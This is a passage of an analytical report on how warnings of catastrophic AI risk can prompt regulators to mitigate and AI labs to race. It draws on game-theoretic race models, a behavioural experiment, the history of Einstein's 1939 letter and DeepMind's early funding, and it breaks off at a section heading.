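# Catastrophic AI risk warnings: mitigation by regulators, racing by labs

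## How a warning can change the danger it describes

Philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In this report, "risk warnings" means such forecasts, whether public or private. Some governments have responded to them with safety institutes and laws. Other readers founded or funded companies to build the technology, often believing it was coming anyway. A warning can therefore reduce or increase the danger it describes. The same thing happened with the atomic bomb, and historians still disagree about how much the warning mattered.

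In the summer of 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard feared that German scientists would use newly discovered uranium fission to make a bomb. He drafted a letter to President Franklin D. Roosevelt and asked Albert Einstein, who was far better known, to sign it. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein wrote that uranium might become an important source of energy "in the immediate future" and asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He added that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

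Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, brought him the letter that October. According to the Library of Congress (2020), an Advisory Committee on Uranium had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments by November. In 1940 information from Britain made a weapon look more likely, and in 1942 the United States began the Manhattan Project to build one. Germany never came close to a bomb, as the Nuclear Museum notes in its history of the letter. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

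The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's letter to Roosevelt "vital", but the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the bomb depended on it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 the American uranium committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. Britain's own committee judged a bomb much easier to build, and Britain sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, then took the work away from the uranium committee and sped it up. Wellerstein's case is stronger because he can identify a point when the work started by the letter nearly failed to lead to a bomb. The letter did start one phase of the American work, but it is much less certain that it brought the bomb forward by even a month.

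### Forecasts that act on their own subject

A *reflexive forecast* is a forecast that changes the outcome it is about, because people act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) illustrated the idea with an invented example in which a rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more of them, and the bank fails. Merton observed that predictions in astronomy have no such effect, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. He also gave an example much closer to an arms race, in which two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war.

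Merton mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that makes itself fail, only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy". *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets, gives an everyday example in which a service forecasts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to that route and fill it. A forecast of a jam can also fail if enough drivers hear it and avoid the route.

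A *self-defeating warning* makes a harm less likely because its readers act to prevent it. A *self-fulfilling warning* leads its readers to act in ways that make the harm more likely. The outcome is therefore a poor way to judge either kind of warning. Someone who warns of a traffic jam looks foolish if drivers stay away and the road is empty. If a rumour that a bank is failing causes a run that ruins it, the person who started the rumour can, as Merton noted, cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right.

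Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate forecasting was generally impossible in economics, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that an accurate forecast can exist even when people react to it. Let *p* be the chance of harm that a forecaster announces, and *f(p)* the chance after people have acted on the announcement. The forecast is accurate if *f(p) = p*. If *f* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the resulting chance, at least one accurate forecast exists between 0 and 1.

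An invented example shows why accuracy may be the wrong aim. Suppose that announcing a probability *p* of harm makes the actual probability *f(p) = 0.5 − 0.25p*, because louder warnings produce more precaution. Announcing no danger leaves the chance of harm at 50%, and the accurate forecast is 40%. Announcing 80% is badly wrong, because the chance falls to 30%, but it makes the public safer. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that accurate forecasts are always achievable in such cases but not always desirable, because a forecaster can sometimes do better by steering the outcome. The same warning has the opposite effect if readers respond to talk of danger by building the dangerous thing. If *f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p*, announcing 80% instead of no danger raises the chance of harm from 10% to 50%.

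Merton required the original belief to be false. This is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can check how dangerous the technology would have been if no one had said anything. Michael Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) offers a more usable test, which asks whether the outcome would change if the belief changed. If police attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd fights back, the test is whether the crowd would have gone home had the police held back. This can be asked without settling whether the crowd was violent by nature.

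Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what they are doing, as the depositors do when they blame the bank. The founder of an AI company may understand that a new company adds to the competition and start it anyway. Under Biggs's definition, that would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it can still be a self-fulfilling warning in the sense used here, which concerns only the warning's effect on the danger.

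### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued ways true information can do harm. One is the *attention hazard*, in which drawing attention to a powerful idea can increase risk even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among a vast number of options. Bostrom suggests that if a country's security experts talk mostly about defence against viral attacks, an enemy may infer that viral weapons are especially promising.

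Silence is not a simple remedy because, as Bostrom points out, clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. An adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable. Bostrom also acknowledges that his own field, the study of existential risk (threats to the survival or future of humanity), might do more harm than good. He stops short of claiming that such studies reduce risk on balance, writing that one "likes to believe" they do.

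His example assumes an enemy, but an AI warning can draw people to the technology even without one. The warning describes the technology as immensely powerful as well as dangerous, and power attracts investors and ambitious engineers who wish nobody any harm. Bostrom's discussion of military research is closer to this case. He argues that a country already far ahead in conventional weapons might weaken its own security by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one, since the knowledge would eventually leak to them.

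### Three claims inside one warning

Most warnings about advanced AI make three separate claims: that the technology would be dangerous (the danger claim), that it is feasible soon (the nearness claim), and that someone will build it regardless (the inevitability claim). A reader may accept one and ignore the others, and how readers act depends largely on which they accept.

The danger claim concerns catastrophic risks, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines as risks of events that would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. AGI, *artificial general intelligence*, means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do; *superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A reader who accepts only the danger claim has reason for restraint or for *mitigation*, meaning action to lower the chance or size of the harm, such as testing, rules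 or a slower pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to prompt this response and so prevent the disaster it forecasts. In *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the book's website, they say they wrote the book hoping the world would wake up to the dangers of superintelligence.

The claim that AGI is near is harder to control, because legislators take it to mean that there is little time to write rules, while investors take it as a sign of when they might get their money back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that optimistic AGI forecasts attract funding and talent and also signal urgency to regulators. It compares these forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry used Moore's Law as a planning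 baseline, firms and governments based their investments on it, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, argues that people who wanted to slow AGI down instead sped it up by announcing that it was close. He also thinks their dates were badly wrong, so on his view the easy remedy is to warn of the danger without giving dates. Someone who sincerely expects AGI within a few years cannot do that without hiding the part of their forecast that makes the danger urgent.

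The inevitability claim removes the main reason for holding back. In The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, the claim is that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, employees would leave for competitors, investors would sue and "China will continue regardless". A reader who believes this may conclude that one company's restraint would only change who develops the technology first, and a worried founder may then decide that it had better be someone careful. Combined with the nearness claim, it gives a reason to invest now. It is also the claim most likely to come true because people believe it, as with Merton's two nations, since each competitor that enters the race gives the others more reason to think the race cannot be stopped.

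Einstein's letter made all three claims, though not equally strongly. He warned that a bomb could destroy a port. He considered a chain reaction almost certain in the near future, but a bomb "much less certain". His evidence that Germany would build one was only a halted sale of ore and some research in Berlin. Even so, Sachs stressed the possible German use of the work, and Roosevelt, who understood the warning to mean that the Nazis should not "blow us up", funded research.

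### Regulators, labs and what would tell between them

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Three of them have founders or early backers who took risk warnings seriously. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Google bought it in 2014, and it now makes the Gemini models as Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It later set up a commercial arm to raise money, and it released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with an emphasis on safety research. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes directly with the other two.

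The public bodies that received the warnings differ mainly in what they can force others to do. Safety institutes are government teams that test AI models and study their risks; the United Kingdom set up the first in 2023. Their technical staff can examine a model closely, but most institutes cannot forbid its release. Legislatures, such as the European Parliament or the California legislature, can impose duties on companies, and regulators enforce those duties with penalties. Presidents and prime ministers control budgets and diplomacy. They can also decline to act, or speed up development, citing national security.

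One simple account holds that regulators respond to warnings of catastrophic AI risk by mitigating it, while labs respond by racing. *Racing* means developing AI faster, or with less caution, to be ahead of a rival. An opinion article in Salon (2024) makes the strongest version of the claim about labs, that no group has "done more to accelerate the race to build AGI" than those who fear it. It points out that such people helped to found the companies, gave some of them crucial early money and made the idea of AGI popular. This shows that they were involved, but not whether the race would have been any slower without them.

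The claim that warnings lead regulators to mitigate and labs to race would be weakened if a lab delayed a profitable model because of a warning, or pressed for binding rules that would slow it along with its rivals. It would also be weakened if a government responded to the same warning by refusing to regulate or by funding a faster programme, as Roosevelt's did with the atomic bomb. A lab's actions are better evidence than its statements, because calling for caution costs it little, while postponing a release costs it revenue. People within a lab can also respond differently to a warning. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), but most of his former colleagues, who had much the same information, stayed.

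The account would also fail if the warnings made no difference. A law that follows a warning may have passed because of a scandal, and founders who cite a warning may have been willing to start their company for the money alone. Judging this requires the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the warning. That depends partly on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing.

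Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their discovery of fission in Germany in January 1939. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, wrote after the war that a physicist named Philip Abelson had been about to make the same discovery and that the Americans would have had it "within a few weeks". Wellerstein quotes him with approval. If Lawrence was right, Hahn and Strassmann were highly replaceable, and keeping their results secret would have delayed the bomb by a few weeks at most.

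The calculation is more complicated for a company, because a replacement might have arrived years later, had less money, or been more careless about safety, and each of these would change the danger. Wellerstein himself cautions that history is a chaotic system in which nobody can remove one variable and know the result. The *net effect* of the warnings is the change they cause in the chance of catastrophe, counting all their good and bad consequences. Estimating it requires a similar calculation for every law and company the warnings may have influenced.

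## Why a developer who believes the warning may still speed up

A founder who believes AI could cause a catastrophe may still start an AI company, reasoning that someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first. The heads of several frontier labs have defended their companies with roughly this argument.

### The founder's inequality

An invented example shows what this reasoning depends on. Let *d_o* be the chance of catastrophe if another lab is the first to build AGI, and *d_s* the chance if the founder's own lab is first. The founder's lab has a chance *w* of being first. Its entry also adds a risk *r* for everyone, because one more competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. If the founder stays out, the danger is *d_o*. If the founder enters, it is *w × d_s + (1 − w) × d_o + r*. Entering therefore lowers the danger when

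*r < w × (d_o − d_s)*

Suppose the founder puts *d_o* at 20%, *d_s* at 10% and *w* at 0.3, which makes the right-hand side 3 percentage points. If one more competitor adds 2 points of risk, entering lowers the danger from 20% to 19%, so a founder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should start the company.

If a more serious warning persuades the founder that both dangers are twice as large, 40% and 20%, the threshold rises from 3 points to 6. A founder who expects to add 4 points of risk would stay out before reading the warning but enter after reading it. If the warning also doubles the founder's estimate of *r*, every term doubles and the decision stays the same.

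The effect of a warning therefore depends on which of these numbers it changes. A warning that adds 10 points to both dangers leaves the threshold at 3. But if a warning persuades the founder that no lab could control the technology, *d_s* becomes equal to *d_o*, the threshold falls to zero, and the founder has no safety reason to enter. Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim about control in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

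The founder also has to judge their own carefulness, and other founders are making the same judgement. Suppose the danger is 20% if none of them enters. Three then enter, each with a 0.3 chance of being first and each adding 2 percentage points of risk. All three believe their own lab would be twice as safe as the rest, but only one is right. The danger is now 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% + 6% = 23%. Without the careful founder it would have been 24%, so that founder helped, but the other two followed the same reasoning and made things worse. Two of the three would have to be right about themselves to bring the danger back to 20%.

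A regulator with authority over every lab can reduce *d_o* directly. If it holds them all to the careful founder's standard, the danger falls from 20% to 10% without any new company, and *w* no longer matters because every lab is equally safe. A warning that doubles both dangers doubles the rule's benefit, from 10 percentage points to 20. The regulator and the founder can agree on every probability and still respond to the warning in opposite ways, because they control different things.

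A government that cannot bind foreign labs faces the same choice as the founder. Suppose safety rules would cut the danger from its own labs from 20% to 10%, but also cut the chance that one of them is first from 0.7 to 0.5. If foreign labs carry a 20% danger too, the rules lower the total risk from 20% to 15%. If the government believes the foreign danger is 50%, the same rules raise its estimate of the total risk from 29% to 30%. Many governments would also count a rival's victory as a serious harm even without a catastrophe, which gives them another reason not to slow down.

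### How competition affects care

The inequality treats the founder's carefulness as fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead modelled a race in which competition determines how careful each team is. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

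A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the equilibrium level of safety with *n* teams is *μ/(en)*, capped at 1, which is full safety. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. A third team raises the risk to 33%, far more than the 3-point increase the founder in the earlier example could accept, and five teams raise it to 60%. Halving enmity to *e* = 0.5 brings the risk back to zero with three teams and down to 20% with five.

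The most surprising result is that the risk rises as the teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same values of *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows its own, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When all capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by *e*.

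In exceptional cases, when enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, public knowledge of every team's capability is safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, and both enmity (*e*) and the relative importance of skill (*μ*) at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private knowledge. Complete ignorance is still safer, at 50%. This matters for warnings because a claim that AGI is near usually rests on evidence of the leading labs' progress, which other labs can read.

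These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety slows every team by the same amount, that only the first AI matters, and that all the teams are equally concerned about disaster. A founder who expects to stay careful is therefore claiming to be an exception to the model. A lab with a long lead can be more cautious, but a new company that catches up shortens that lead and gives the leader a reason to take more risk.

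### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten everyone into waiting, because the loser of the race suffers the catastrophe too.

In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the harm a catastrophe does to each player, *I* the cost of deploying it and *S* the share of the value that goes to the player who waits. The player who deploys first expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The player who waits expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. Both payoffs include the catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels when a player compares them. If the player who deploys first gets all the value (*S* = 0), deploying first is better than waiting whenever *V* exceeds *I/π*, however large *D*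 is.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% (*π* = 0.8), *I* = 4 and *D* = 100. Each player will deploy once AGI is worth 5, but the expected gain doesn't cover the expected loss from catastrophe until AGI is worth 30. Tan calls the range between 5 and 30 the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. A warning that doubles *D* makes no player more cautious, because the first threshold stays at 5, but it widens the suicide region by raising the second threshold to 55.

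Nuclear deterrence works differently in the same framework. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking first, and a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a developer if the rival's system goes wrong.

This conclusion depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys when that player would have, with the same chance of catastrophe. Waiting alone therefore never gives safety research more time. In a more hopeful 2025 model for RAND, an American research institute, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Their players are deciding whether to start racing, while Tan's are already in a race. If both models are right, the same warning could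 restrain developers before a race begins but have no effect once it is under way.

So far the two players are equally safe. If one believes that it is safer than its rival, the catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and sets it equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of safety, so doubling *D* doubles the premium. With *D* at 100, a player that puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80% has a premium of 10. That is more than the deployment cost of 4, so this player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value.

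The premium closely matches the right-hand side of the founder's inequality, since the difference in safety is *d_o − d_s*. But the model has no equivalent of *r*, so a player never weighs the risk that its own haste adds. Tan connects the premium to the "unilateralist's curse", in which a well-meaning group tends to do harm when any member can act alone, because the member who acts is likely to be the one who most overrates the benefit.

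Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, the cost of global ruin, which has no effect on equally safe players and speeds up those who think themselves safer. It would help only if it led governments to change what the players stand to win or lose. They could impose a liability on the developer alone, but it would have to be 2*D* to raise the players' deployment threshold to the one chosen by a planner who counts both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much collateral. Governments could also make the players share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the value would raise the threshold from 5 to 55, the planner's figure.

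### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. It models three labs passing through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A lab that reaches the end of the period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but an accident at any lab destroys the value of all three.

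Racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff, they would use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance. The rule ignores losses to anyone outside the industry, so even companies that cared only about their joint interests would want to go much more slowly than they do when racing.

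The gap comes from what each lab counts when deciding whether to wait another month. Gan measures the benefit of waiting as a fall in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab will wait only if the reduction is at least about 0.083, or 33 times as large. Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, but most of it (0.075) comes from the contest for the prize.

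| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule level alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All labs raise safety spending from 5% to 25% and still race | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 12% |
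| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, a rule that binds every lab slows the race to the coordinated pace. So does an ideal form of open source in which all the labs publish their capability findings at once, so that none can get ahead. Real releases fall short of this ideal because labs publish late and keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

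Voluntary pledges do not slow the race, because each lab would gain by breaking them. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. It does not slow the race either, because it sets no limit on speed. Gan accepts that the accord's audits could lower the danger by increasing safety work, but in the model the labs respond to greater safety by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain.

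One lab holding back achieves 27% of what the common rule would. Gan presents this as a small effect, but it is still a fall of 18 percentage points, and the rivals slow down too. In this model, a founder would be wrong to think that holding back merely gives someone else the lead, because every lab's research adds to the danger, whoever wins.

The model also implies a high value for *r* in the founder's inequality. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three, so the third lab adds 22 points. Even if a founder with a one-in-three chance of being first were certain to build a perfectly safe system, the inequality would justify adding less than 18 points. The comparison is rough, because Gan's labs are all equally dangerous, with no careful newcomer among them, but it suggests how optimistic the founder's figure of 2 points may be.

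Several of these numbers are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The 69 months and the 6% are the model's results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest for the prize explains less of the gap.

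Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the extra time. If it made none, waiting would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and in the model labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who doubts that the extra months would produce useful safety work therefore has a reason to reject the whole argument for slowing down.

### An experiment on falling behind

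All three models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished the task. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental currency. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance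 of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. The standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) was −0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

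Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32. Their regressions suggest that people in this group chose Unsafe more often, as one would expect, although one caption in the paper states the reverse.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In a regression that controlled for race position and the player's own last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice.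 For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

These findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and the regressions explain little of the variation in what people did. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot test Tan's claim that the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision. The findings give some support to a simpler idea, that people respond more to what a rival has just done than to the stated size of a risk. The head of a lab who sees a competitor release a model early may do the same, whatever either of them believes about the danger.

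### The case against racing

The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* rejects the view that racing is in a country's own interest. Advocates of racing usually assume that whoever builds AGI first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. On that assumption, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper revises the payoffs step by step until the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

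| What the two countries do | Payoff to a country, according to advocates of racing | Payoff after the paper's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

When both race, the payoff falls because haste increases several separate dangers: loss of control of an AI system, deliberate misuse, a preventive war to stop a rival from finishing first, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions addresses only the loss of control. The other dangers require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time. Racing also makes much safety research less useful, since discovering that a system is dangerous helps only if its developer can hold it back.

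A country gains less from racing alone because a lead may not let it dominate the others. A country slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. Countries also gain more from mutual restraint because they could share safety research and check that each was keeping its promises.

The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. Only the order of the payoffs in the paper is meant to matter. But if the revised numbers are taken literally, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three. With the original numbers, holding back is never the better choice, however likely the rival is to do the same.

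One objection to holding back is that the rival will race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain of this, but argues that no one can be certain. It adds that racing may provoke the rival into racing too, as with Merton's two nations. The 2025 paper also argues that no race between countries had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. Tan disagrees, and describes the United States and China as accelerating in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. The disagreement matters because in a stag hunt the right choice depends on what the other side is already doing.

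According to the paper, countries could try to keep a rival from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence. This might gain time, but it could also lead to military escalation, and sabotage would become harder as AI came to need fewer large data centres. The paper argues instead for agreements with inspections and penalties, and cites Cold War cooperation as evidence that rivals can reach them.

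Its argument concerns countries, but it also exposes a weakness in the founder's inequality, which holds other labs' behaviour fixed apart from the small addition *r*. If a new company persuades investors and governments that the race is real, *r* includes every competitor that enters as a result. The argument is less useful to a founder whose rivals are already racing, because racing is then the better response even with the revised payoffs. A government in that position can still offer its rival a treaty and threaten penalties for breaking it, but a founder has no such power over other companies and can only ask governments to use theirs.

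## DeepMind, 2009–2014: a founder who warned of extinction and an investor met through the warners

In 2010 hardly anyone was trying to build AGI, so DeepMind's founders had no race to join. One of them, Shane Legg, already thought AGI might wipe out humanity. In an interview in June 2011, when the company was less than a year old, he said the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

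### What Legg warned of

Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer before starting a doctorate in 2003. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a notice of his thesis defence from the Swiss university USI, gives his subject as AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. Roughly, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but researchers can try to approximate it.

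With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, Legg also proposed a measure of intelligence. An agent *π* scores

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

The sum runs over all computable environments *μ*. *V(π, μ)* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K(μ)* is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simpler environments count more. An agent is intelligent by this definition if it achieves its goals in many different settings. The formula has no term for whether those goals are good for people, so a catastrophic machine could score as highly as a helpful one. Legg ended the thesis by saying that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity.

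After his doctorate and before DeepMind existed, Legg won a $10,000 Canadian prize for his work from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to a listing for one of his talks (estropico, 2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute, an American non-profit, in 2000, and by 2009 it was the best-known group warning about superintelligence.

On 31 October 2009, Legg spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described the talk two days later. On his last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers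 a thousand times faster than a desktop. Superintelligence might appear there suddenly, with unpredictable results. Legg expected nobody would yet have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

This warning contained all three claims: that AGI was dangerous, near and inevitable. Wood considered two responses. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to safety, because groups around the world worked independently, and reckless to hope that AGI would take longer. He did not suggest founding an AGI company.

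In a 2009 blog post, Legg argued that the Singularity Institute's approach, a single coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, was almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would invest in several promising AGI teams and drop the ones that stalled. It would work on general safety ideas in the background until a team made serious progress, then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. DeepMind became one such team, but no parent organisation existed to slow it down or restrain the others.

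Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, according to the encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind*. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), writes that the two men bonded at a lecture Legg gave in 2009. It may not have been the Halloween lecture, but Wood's notes show what Legg was telling audiences that year.

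Hassabis had different motives. Mallaby portrays him as a scientist who wanted above all to understand reality and who never belonged to the circle around the Singularity Institute. But he shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build it. Under this plan, *w* in the founder's inequality, the founder's chance of being first, is close to 1, and the added risk *r* stays small only as long as no rival appears.

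### The introduction to Peter Thiel

Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence, and he founded the Singularity Institute to build it. Within a few years he came to believe that such a machine would probably be lethal unless its makers first worked out how to give it safe goals. Hagey (2025) traces this change in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* and writes that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and strongly influenced the early AI investments of Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who was also funding much of the institute's work.

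The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with talks on both the benefits and the dangers of superintelligence. Its recruitment notice *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) dates that year's meeting to 14 and 15 August, in San Francisco. Hassabis and Legg both spoke, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked to him about why the game works so well, in particular the tension between bishop and knight. Thiel invited them back to make their pitch.

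DeepMind was founded in November 2010. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became its first major backers, investing £1.4 million (then about $2.25 million). The notice confirms the Summit's scheduled date, but the story of the party comes from what guests told journalists years later. They agree on the main point, that the introduction to Thiel came through Yudkowsky.

The promise of AI seems to have moved Thiel more than the warning did. Hagey describes his complaint that technological progress had stagnated, which would make an ambitious AI company attractive for its own sake. Mallaby adds that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few other people would. In a September 2025 lecture, according to recordings that Gizmodo reported, Thiel said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite trying to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". His hostility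 to the warners fits this reading, but it is weak evidence about his views 15 years earlier.

### Investors who wanted to keep watch

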